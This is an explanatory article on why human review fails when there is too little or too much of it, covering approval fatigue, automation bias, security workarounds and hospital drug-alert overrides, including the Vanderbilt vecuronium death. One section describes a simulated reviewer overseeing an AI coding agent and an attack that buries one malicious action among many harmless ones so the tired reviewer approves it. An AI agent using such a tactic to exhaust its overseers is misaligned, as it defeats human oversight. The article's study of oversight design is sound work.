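# Too little or too much human review: why checks fail to prevent harm and why people work around them

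## How human review fails when there is too little or too much of it

In human review, a person examines a proposed action or decision and can stop it before it takes effect. For example, a pharmacist checks a prescription, a senior engineer reads a colleague's change to live software, a doctor at an insurance company signs the refusal of a claim, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) runs it. Organisations usually enforce review with an approval gate, a point where work cannot proceed until a person or an automated check approves it.

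Some laws also require human review, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. There is less agreement on what the overseers have to achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard suits every kind of review, with or without AI, but it is demanding because a reviewer's signature is not enough to meet it. To reduce harm, the reviewer has to understand the item well enough to see what is wrong with it and have the authority to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

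When an organisation does too little review, harmful actions take effect without anyone having looked at them. Too much review leads reviewers to approve actions without reading them and staff to find ways around the process. The two faults are easy to confuse after an accident because both end with a harmful action that nobody stopped. Adding more review, the natural response, makes another lapse more likely if overload caused the first.

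### Three ways past a reviewer

A harmful item may never reach a reviewer at all, either because no rule called for review or because the filter that selects items for review passed this one as harmless. It may reach a reviewer who approves it without examining it, which is rubber-stamping: the check then exists only on paper. Or the person doing the work may use a workaround, a way of getting the work done that avoids the required check. (A reviewer can also read with care and still judge wrongly. For counting purposes that belongs with rubber-stamping, since in both cases the item reached a person who let it go.)

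An override is different from a workaround. A person who overrides a warning proceeds in a way the system permits, for example by clicking "continue" and typing a reason. This breaks no rule, and the system usually keeps a record. Workarounds tend to leave no record at the review step, so an organisation can have many of them while its approval log shows no problems.

Every check, whether a person or a program performs it, makes two kinds of error: false alarms, when it flags or blocks a harmless item, and misses, when it lets a harmful item through. A stricter check usually has fewer misses but more false alarms. How bad that tradeoff is depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

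*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, reports on a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned women to standard double reading of their scans or to reading with AI support. Among the first 80,033 participants, standard reading found cancer in 5.1 women per 1,000 and had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Because almost all the women were healthy, that rate meant about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, or roughly three for every cancer found. If the disease were ten times rarer and the readers equally skilled, there would be about thirty false alarms for every cancer found. Standard reading also missed some cancers. In the completed trial, another 1.76 women per 1,000 in the standard-reading group had cancers that were discovered between screening rounds, though some of those may not have been visible on the earlier scan.

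Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate. Most people would accept three false alarms for each cancer, but a reviewer of routine office requests may see hundreds of harmless items for each harmful one. The reviewer soon learns, correctly, that the next item is almost certainly fine. Experiments on rare targets, covered with the methods for matching review to risk, test how that expectation affects attention.

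Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, can cause harm from the very first item a person reviews. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice from an AI system made participants far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper also reports that people defer more when the machine's output is harder to verify. This is a problem for review because an organisation is likely to want a second opinion on those same cases. Training may not remove the bias either. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians who had been taught how AI systems work.

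None of this shows that reviewers do better without machine help. In the full Swedish trial, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Because the trial compared two whole procedures, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much, if any, came from the lighter load. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from relying on AI as weaker than the evidence of benefit in bounded detection tasks like this one, because the harm appears in single studies or in studies with design limits.

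Fatigue and automation bias can also worsen each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents act faster than their overseers can follow. Reviewers trust the output too much, stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, and approve repeated requests by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. The report adds that saturation can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it. This makes sense when harmful items are rare, because a reviewer who approves everything is right nearly every time.

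### A simple model

A short formula puts the three failures together:

harmful items getting through = D × [1 − (1 − b) × f × c]

Here D is the number of harmful items, b the share of work that bypasses the gate, f the share of harmful items that the organisation sends to review, and c the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful item at the current workload. Review stops a harmful item only if the item arrives at the gate (1 − b), the filter selects it (f), and the reviewer catches it (c). The product of these three terms is the share of harmful items that review stops, and the rest get through.

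Suppose an organisation takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. These numbers and those below are invented to show how the formula behaves. With no review, all 5 harmful actions get through. If the organisation tries to review everything, the queue is long, so a quarter of the work bypasses review (b = 0.25). All the remaining work is selected for review (f = 1), but the overloaded reviewer catches only one in five of the harmful items (c = 0.2). This lets through 5 × [1 − 0.75 × 1 × 0.2] = 4.25 harmful actions a day. Suppose instead that the reviewer sees only 50 items a day, flagged by a filter that picks out 80% of the harmful ones (f = 0.8). Because the review is lighter, only 5% of the work bypasses it (b = 0.05), and the reviewer has time to read each item and catches 90% of the harmful ones (c = 0.9). This lets through 5 × [1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9] = 1.58 harmful actions a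 day.

| Harmful actions per day (invented numbers) | No review | Review everything | Review 50 flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went around the gate | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Never sent to a reviewer | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sent to a reviewer, who approved | 0 | 3.00 | 0.38 |
| Total getting through | 5 | 4.25 | 1.58 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0.75 | 3.42 |

Reviewing everything removes the failure its designers probably had in mind, in which nobody looks at a harmful item, but it still stops fewer than one harmful action a day. Most of the harmful actions that get through are missed by the reviewer. If a quarter of the work bypasses review, 750 items a day remain, and one person working eight hours has 38 seconds for each. With 50 items a day, the same person would have almost ten minutes for each.

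The conclusion of this example therefore depends mostly on the assumed drop in c from 0.9 to 0.2. Reviewing everything stops more harmful items than the selective scheme whenever (1 − b) × c exceeds 0.684, the share that the selective scheme stops. If a quarter of the work still bypasses the gate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 91% of the harmful items that reach review. If only 5% bypasses it, the reviewer would have to catch more than 72%. These conditions hold where there are few items, where each can be judged at a glance, where the organisation pays for enough reviewers, or where the gate cannot be bypassed. For example, a laboratory that handles three dangerous samples a week should review all of them.

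In this example, with the other numbers unchanged, reviewing everything would do better only if the filter missed more than four in five harmful items. But a filter is liable to miss the same kind of item every time, whereas a tired reviewer's misses are more or less random. Someone who knows the filter's rules can also design a harmful action to get past it. The formula assumes that harmful items are no more likely than others to bypass the gate, which is doubtful when the person bypassing it has something to hide. It counts every harm as equal, so it is a poor guide if one of the five actions would bankrupt the firm and the other four would annoy a customer. It also leaves out the effects of false alarms and delays.

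Most importantly, b, f and c are not independent, although the notation doesn't show this. An organisation can raise f directly by sending more items to review, but this gives reviewers more to read, which tends to lower c, and makes everyone else wait longer, which tends to raise b. How strongly b and c change with f is an empirical question, and the evidence on b comes mainly from research on computer security.

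### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not comply with security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the actual and expected burden of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and, as far as they can see, to the organisation. The effort adds up across rules, and compliance drops once the total exceeds what a person is willing to bear. Beautement and colleagues call this limited willingness the compliance budget, and argue that managers should look after it as they would a financial budget.

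Effort here includes more than time. Sasse's lecture slides on the idea, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list physical and mental work, delay, and the burden of failing at a task and starting it again. They also note that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort. Her examples include staff who spent half an hour a day logging in, and staff who had to create four new passwords a year for systems they opened once or twice a year. Some employees set up "mouse-jigglers", or a toy dipping bird, to stop their screens from locking. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), adds social consequences, following earlier work by Weirich. A person who refuses to share a password with a colleague in a hurry may lose the colleague's trust or seem paranoid.

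The limit also shifts with circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine's *The user is not the enemy*, an article on the 2008 study, lists several factors: organisational culture, how visible monitoring is, how consistent sanctions are, and how much the organisation asks and when. It compares going through airport security after a long night flight with small children to going through the same procedure in an empty airport after a good night's sleep. Kirlappos similarly says that people under pressure to meet deadlines will tolerate less.

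If the effort of following rules accumulates, a pointless approval step in one part of the job leaves staff less willing to comply with an important step elsewhere. The share of staff who go around a critical approval gate then depends partly on unrelated gates, which the manager of the critical gate may have no say over.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews, of about 50 minutes each, with employees of one multinational company. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps they took to protect it. Yet 47 said that the prescribed behaviour slowed their main work, and 53 had run into security mechanisms that blocked it outright. Forty-three said they had gone outside the rules in response to such blocks. One had learned to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so that it would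 get past the company's filter. Another 37 wrote down passwords that they could not remember. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts because access took so long to arrange, and one described a new team member who got access after about four months, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made arrangements "shadow security". Many of the employees were trying to protect the company, for example by copying a file to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleting it. This offers less protection than they may have believed. Their managers often went along with this. Several employees had also reported problems through the proper channels, and 8 said that nobody seemed to take notice.

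The interviews are good evidence that burdensome rules produce workarounds among well-meaning staff, but weaker evidence for a budget in the strict sense. The participants were volunteers from a single firm, the first 120 to answer a notice in the company newsletter. Nobody measured how much effort each person was already spending on security or at what point that person gave up, so the limit is plausible but unquantified. Some workarounds can also be explained without a budget. Kirlappos and colleagues distinguish rules that take too much effort from rules that staff do not know about and rules that staff cannot follow at all. For example, someone may work around a filter because it will never let in a document they need, however patient they are. The counts may well be too low, because the interviewers did not press people to confess to breaches.

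An organisation can't easily solve the problem by punishing people who work around a check. Kirlappos grants that compliance improves a little when detection is likely, but monitoring is expensive, and where workarounds are common there are too many offenders to discipline. The alternative is to ask less of people. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then advised organisations on computer security, relaxed its password guidance in 2015, drawing partly on research by Sasse and her colleagues. According to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which later took over that advisory work, called the old guidance unworkable and cited Sasse's calculation that following it was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month.

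### A simulated reviewer who tires

While the compliance budget concerns the people who have to pass a check, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a paper published in June by an independent researcher, deals with the person who carries it out. In the paper's setting, an AI coding agent proposes actions such as deleting files or deploying software. A second program, the guard, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer.

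Turan labeled 125 such actions by hand: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval, and 31 that the guard should block. Most were deliberately difficult, including disguised destructive commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Turan then assigned a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. Assuming a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Most calls for more oversight rest on this intuition, which is sound if the reviewer is perfect.

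The simulation replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th review and reaches the floor at the 65th. A reviewer who receives all 125 actions therefore has only a 20% chance of catching each dangerous action in nearly half the queue.

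Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions getting through at the best setting | Dangerous actions getting through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
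| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, harm was lowest when the guard escalated fewer than all actions. With a capacity of 25, 42% of dangerous actions got through at the best setting, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything. Even the best setting escalated 64% of the 125 actions, which meant 80 reviews, more than three times what the reviewer could handle at full attention. The guard was so poor at telling these difficult actions apart that a tired human was often still worth asking. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 reduced harm more than choosing the best threshold did.

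Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from that assumption. Without the decline of two points per review, the reviewer would catch everything and full escalation would let nothing through. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. Measurements of fatigue among people approving agents' commands at permission prompts are the better test of that premise. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to ordinary work, because two thirds of the 125 simulated actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, and the share in ordinary work is likely to be tiny.

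The labels are open to dispute. To see how far reviewers would agree about risk, Turan had a language model label all 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three personas was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. No human reviewers took part, and they might agree more or less than the personas did. If people do differ about what counts as dangerous, then D in the formula above depends partly on who labels the actions.

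Turan also used the fatigue curve to simulate an attack in which an adversary hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, so that the reviewer is worn out by the time the malicious one arrives. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26% of them, the attack failed every time until the attacker had sent about 100. The lighter policy only delayed the attack, which succeeded about 80% of the time under either guard at around 250 harmless actions.

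## Hospital medication checks: ignored warnings and barcode workarounds

Hospital computers record warnings about drugs and what the doctor or nurse did next, so they provide real counts, whereas Turan chose how quickly the simulated reviewer tires. In many hospitals, one program checks an order as the doctor prescribes, a pharmacist reviews it, and another program checks the drug at the bedside before a nurse gives the dose. Doctors override most warnings from the prescribing program, and nurses have found many ways around the bedside program, but there is good evidence that both reduce errors.

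### Warnings when a doctor prescribes

When a doctor enters an order in the hospital's prescribing system, the program checks the drug and dose against a database of known dangers and the patient's record, including other medicines and allergies. If the order matches a rule, for example because two drugs together can disturb the heart's rhythm, a warning interrupts the doctor, who can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning. Some systems ask for a reason or a password before allowing an override.

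In the doctoral thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) describes leading the project that brought such a system to the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam. Doctors there complained of too many useless warnings and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. The thesis includes a review, first published in 2006, of 17 papers on the subject. In most of the studies that counted how often doctors overrode warnings, the rate was between 49% and 96%. The table gives a selection.

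| Warning | Setting | Share that doctors overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Serious overdose | Teaching hospital | 27% |
| Seven life-threatening drug combinations | Teaching hospital, Boston | 57% |
| Wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease | Teaching hospital, New York | 68% |
| Drug allergy | Teaching hospital, Seattle | 69% |
| Critical drug interaction | Teaching hospital, Seattle | 88% |
| Drug allergy | Primary care, Boston | 91% |
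| Medium-severity drug interaction | Primary care, Boston | 96% |

In the Boston primary care study, doctors overrode the most severe interaction warnings about as often as the least severe (89% and 85%). At a Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from about half to about three quarters over five years. Doctors may have been learning to ignore the warnings, but a growing number of repeat warnings about the same patients could also explain the rise.

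Override rates have not improved much since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction warnings at one hospital in 2020, and doctors overrode 92% of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, reports a median override rate of 87% for such warnings. It also describes an academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 warnings per admission. A later inspection found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer warnings.

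Many of the excess warnings come from rules that don't account for the patient's circumstances. Van der Sijs found high override rates when doctors were renewing a prescription, when one of two interacting drugs was a skin cream or similar, and when the record listed a vague "allergy" that might only have been an upset stomach. Other warnings appear by mistake. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in August 2025, describes a warning that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

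*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, provides some direct evidence on fatigue. It reports a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 warnings per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, and also described themselves as less vigilant. But busier wards probably produce both more warnings and more tired nurses, and the study relied partly on nurses' self-reports.

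### How many overrides are mistakes?

An override rate of 90% could mean that doctors are negligent, but it could equally mean that 90% of the warnings were wrong, or that they were right and the doctors had already dealt with the danger. A doctor may know that two drugs interact and prescribe both anyway because the patient needs them, then order blood tests to watch for problems. Van der Sijs counts this as a justified override. Doctors can also err by obeying a mistaken warning, which may deprive the patient of the best treatment.

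The studies that examined patients' records mostly support doctors' decisions to override warnings. In two of the studies in van der Sijs's review, 36.5% and 39% of warnings were false alarms. Reviewers in one of these two studies agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid warnings. In three studies, patients suffered harm from a drug after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Much of this harm was the ordinary risk of a treatment the patient needed. Of the two studies that judged whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

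Even a 0.8% rate of harm can affect many patients in a hospital. The hospital with 7,098 warnings had about 6,500 overrides. If 0.8% of those led to preventable harm, about 50 patients would have been harmed. This is only a rough illustration, because the 0.8% comes from primary care in another city. Doctors were also less reliable on some kinds of warning. In the New York study of doses for patients with kidney disease, they overrode 48% of the correct warnings.

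*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* shows how both findings can hold at once. Only one warning in eleven called for action before the patient's next regular visit, and in those cases the doctor had not taken it. Doctors would have been right to ignore the other ten, which were irrelevant to the patient or concerned a problem the doctor was already managing. In one survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them.

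A hospital therefore can't judge from the override rate alone whether its doctors are careless. It has to read the patients' records for a sample of overrides. High override rates also don't mean that computerised prescribing is useless. Van der Sijs cites an American study in which it cut uncaught serious errors by 86%. Part of that gain came from replacing illegible handwriting, and it took four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the warnings.

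### The scan at the bedside

Even when a doctor orders the right drug, a nurse can give the wrong one or give the right one to the wrong patient. Few later checks can catch these mistakes, so they are more likely than prescribing mistakes to reach the patient. Barcode scanning adds a check before the nurse gives the drug. The nurse scans a badge to log in, collects the drugs, compares their labels with the patient's electronic record, and scans the barcode on each package and then on the patient's wristband. The program checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order. If they match, the nurse gives the drug and records it. Otherwise, the program shows an alert, and the nurse can fix the problem or override the alert and state a reason.

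Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used these systems between 2003 and 2006. The study covered a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast, with further interviews at another East Coast hospital. The researchers observed nurses giving drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and joined an exercise to map every way the process could fail. They also analysed one month's log of overrides from the four East Coast hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

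They found 15 types of workaround. Seven involved skipping a step, such as scanning the wristband or having a second nurse confirm a high-risk drug. One was recording a dose as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven were steps the nurses had invented. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts, supply cupboards and clipboards, and some wore them on belt rings or up their sleeves like bangles. If a dose took four tablets, a nurse might scan one package four times, assuming the other three were identical. Some muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients. Others left the computer cart in the corridor because it did not fit through the door, so they could not see a warning that they were about to treat the wrong person.

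Koppel and colleagues traced these habits to 31 causes. The override log gives an idea of how often some arose. These are the main reasons nurses entered in December 2005, with a few rarer ones for comparison.

| Reason for override | Patient scan | Drug scan |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode would not scan, no cause given | 318 | 24,620 |
| Drug had no readable barcode | 0 | 5,062 |
| Wristband missing or unreadable | 3,631 | 0 |
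| Dead battery, or broken or missing equipment | 1,334 | 575 |
| Package held a different dose or form from the order | 0 | 1,098 |
| Patient in isolation, off the unit or treated elsewhere | 703 | 259 |
| Patient asleep, agitated or otherwise occupied | 98 | 29 |
| Scanning slower or harder than another method, including in emergencies | 12 | 35 |
| Order not yet in the system, often because it was urgent | 7 | 8 |

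Most of these are faults in equipment, packaging or supply that no nurse could fix at the bedside. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan them. If the pharmacy sent a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, a nurse who did everything correctly would still get an alert. Urgent care rarely appears in the log, but nurses have the best reason to put the patient ahead of scanning in an emergency.

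The reasons in the log may be unreliable because the nurses chose them themselves. "Would not scan" accounts for about three quarters of the drug overrides, but the log does not show how hard each nurse tried, and few people would type that they had skipped a safety check because it was slow. Koppel and colleagues' observations partly make up for this weakness. They show that nurses skipped checks to save time as well as because of faulty equipment. This is consistent with the idea of a compliance budget, but the study did not measure effort.

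Nurses overrode the check for 4.2% of patient identifications and 10.3% of drug doses. These rates look much lower than the doctors' mainly because Koppel and colleagues divided by all doses, most of which caused no alert, whereas the doctors' rates are shares of warnings. Over a later twelve-month period at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed the drug or the patient in response to 23,828 alerts, or about 2,000 a month. The December log contains nearly 38,000 overrides, which suggests roughly nineteen overrides for every correction, a ratio close to that of the prescribing warnings. Still, each correction may have kept a patient from getting the wrong drug.

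The log also misses the most worrying cases, because when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband taped to a doorjamb, the system records a correct check. A hospital that disciplined nurses for overrides might record fewer of them while more nurses scanned copied barcodes. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the correct procedure easier than the workaround and coaching staff instead of punishing them.

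The best evidence that scanning works comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), a study by Poon and colleagues. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at an academic medical centre, on units that had not yet introduced scanning and on units that had. Excluding doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. The rate of errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Errors in copying out doctors' orders fell from 6.1% of orders to zero.

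The study did not assign units at random, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the improvement. The hospital introduced an electronic record of doses along with the scanners, and the record probably explains why copying errors stopped. If nurses there used workarounds as nurses elsewhere did, errors fell despite the workarounds, and scanning might prevent more errors if nurses always followed the procedure.

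The share of American hospitals scanning barcodes at the bedside rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises an observational study from that year that found the old problems still rampant. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review from July 2025, again lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes. A hospital can also be counted as using scanning even if some of its departments have no scanners.

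### A death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a 75-year-old woman was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. On 26 December, staff took her to radiology for a scan, and she asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative whose generic name is midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

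The radiology nurses declined to give the drug because someone would have to monitor the patient afterwards. An intensive care nurse, who was helping colleagues and training a new employee that day, agreed to give it. Her unit kept its drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has approved the order. She looked for Versed under the patient's name and did not find it, although it was available according to the cabinet's records. She then used the override, which lets nurses take drugs without a pharmacist's approval in an emergency, and typed "VE".

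The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user chose otherwise, so Versed did not come up. The first result was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, while leaving the patient conscious. The cabinet displayed a message that the drug was not on the patient's list and another, in a red box, that overrides were for urgent orders. The nurse, who was talking to her trainee, continued and took out the vial at 2:59. Its cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The vial held a powder, whereas Versed comes only as a liquid. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes that the nurse saw the powder and turned the vial over to read how to dissolve it, but never read the drug's name on the front.

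Radiology had no barcode scanner because the hospital was adding scanning one department at a time and had not reached radiology yet. A scan would have raised an alert because the vial held vecuronium and the order was for midazolam. The nurse might have overridden that alert too, but it would have appeared when she already had the vial in her hand, and it would have been about the drug itself. She gave the injection and left. Radiology staff could see the patient on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. An employee who had come to move the patient found her unresponsive, and the call for emergency help went out at 3:29. The patient died early the next morning.

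In a statement reproduced in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, the hospital blamed a staff member who "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms". But the two messages and the label all depended on the nurse stopping to read them, and none of them could stop her from continuing. Vecuronium also got too little review at the cabinet. It was on the hospital's own list of high-risk drugs, yet PSQH points out that the hospital required no specific precautions before a nurse removed it by override.

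There are also signs of the opposite problem. The patient was not in an emergency, and a nurse who cannot find an approved sedative in the cabinet is likely to treat the override as normal procedure. The nurse in this case later told the state nursing board that she and her colleagues used it every day. As a defendant, she had an interest in saying so, but her account fits the wider pattern. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review from April 2025, reports that many studies found needlessly frequent overrides, with causes such as queues at the cabinet and confusion about when the rules allow an override. A message that appears whenever someone wants routine supplies quickly is a poor way to warn a nurse that a drug can be lethal.

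Federal inspectors who arrived unannounced in the autumn of 2018 found that the hospital had not reported the death to the state, and that its policies gave no guidance on monitoring patients after such drugs. They also criticised its analysis of the event for adding no safeguards for other paralysing drugs that nurses could obtain by override. The check on the cause of death had also failed, because the medical examiner's office declined the case after hearing only of a possible medication error, which the caller described as hearsay. The government threatened to cut the hospital off from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, unless it corrected the deficiencies, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*.

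Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit organisation that studies drug errors, objected that the right response was to fix the system. In 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to probation. The verdict did not address how many other nurses had clicked through the same messages when the drug in the drawer was harmless.

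### Hard stops and better warnings

After the death, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could take by override, but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug. Doctors need such a drug immediately when they put a breathing tube into a failing patient, and the hospital argued that a delay would endanger more patients than an extra safeguard would protect. When a hospital pharmacist demonstrated the process to the inspectors in November 2018, typing "RO" and selecting rocuronium opened the drawer.

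Prescribing poses the same dilemma. A hard stop is a warning that the doctor cannot override. It eliminates rubber-stamping for the combinations it covers, but it can also block the right drug if the rule or the patient's record is wrong. Van der Sijs mentions a hospital whose system never let doctors override a penicillin allergy warning, and adds that allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct. A patient with a serious infection and a mistaken allergy entry could then miss the best antibiotic. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, led by Brian Strom, tested a near-hard stop that prevented doctors from combining a blood thinner with a common antibiotic. It greatly reduced such orders, but the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment that several patients needed.

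Hospitals can limit this danger by keeping hard stops for the few drug combinations that are almost never justified and giving milder warnings, or none, for the rest. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One tiered its warnings by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to the summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

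The 100% reflects a hard stop in the top tier, which made doctors give up one of the two drugs whether or not they agreed. The 34% reflects what doctors did when they had a choice, which was to go ahead with about two thirds of the combinations that the service rated most dangerous. The comparison therefore shows that a hard stop prevents these combinations from being prescribed, but it is weaker evidence on whether sorting warnings makes doctors pay more attention. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could also have affected the results.

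Evidence is mixed on whether indicating severity makes doctors pay more attention to warnings. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatient care in which doctors accepted severe warnings only slightly more often than others. When van der Sijs's hospital added each warning's severity to its text, doctors were better informed but overrode more warnings. This may have been an improvement if the labels helped them dismiss trivial warnings, but it hardly shows that labels make people comply.

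*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, reports more recent figures from a hospital with three levels of warning. Mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels, so these differences can't be attributed to the level alone. The 52,146 reminders made up 42% of all alerts but accounted for only 517, or about 1%, of the 40,877 prescriptions that the system stopped. Whether it would be wise to drop the reminders depends on how dangerous those 517 prescriptions were, which can't be determined from the totals.

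It is hard to get staff to agree on which warnings to drop, even among those that doctors nearly always ignore. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, a study by van der Sijs and colleagues, asked 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists whether the hospital could safely switch off 24 such warnings, and found few opportunities to do so. A warning that is useless to a heart specialist may be new information for a surgeon. Showing it only to the surgeon would help, but the system would then have to identify who is reading.

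Another approach is to tailor warnings to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in October 2025, examined warnings that appeared when a doctor prescribed certain painkillers to a patient whose genetic test showed that the body breaks them down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%), and the rate barely changed between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 40% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before and about 96%, calculated from the remaining figures, when the patient had not. The doctors seem to have read the warnings and weighed them against the patient's history, although earlier tolerance of a drug does not guarantee that it is safe.

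Software can also learn which warnings matter. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, published in January 2026, describes MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer warnings than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its warnings were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescription changes. If that last figure is a rate per warning, as seems likely, the total number of changes would have fallen to about 8% of the original, because there were only about a hundredth as many warnings. That could still be worthwhile if most of the lost changes were trivial, but a hospital would need to check. In Boston, the same product gave 10,668 warnings, of which the existing system would have missed 68%. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample to be clinically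 valid.

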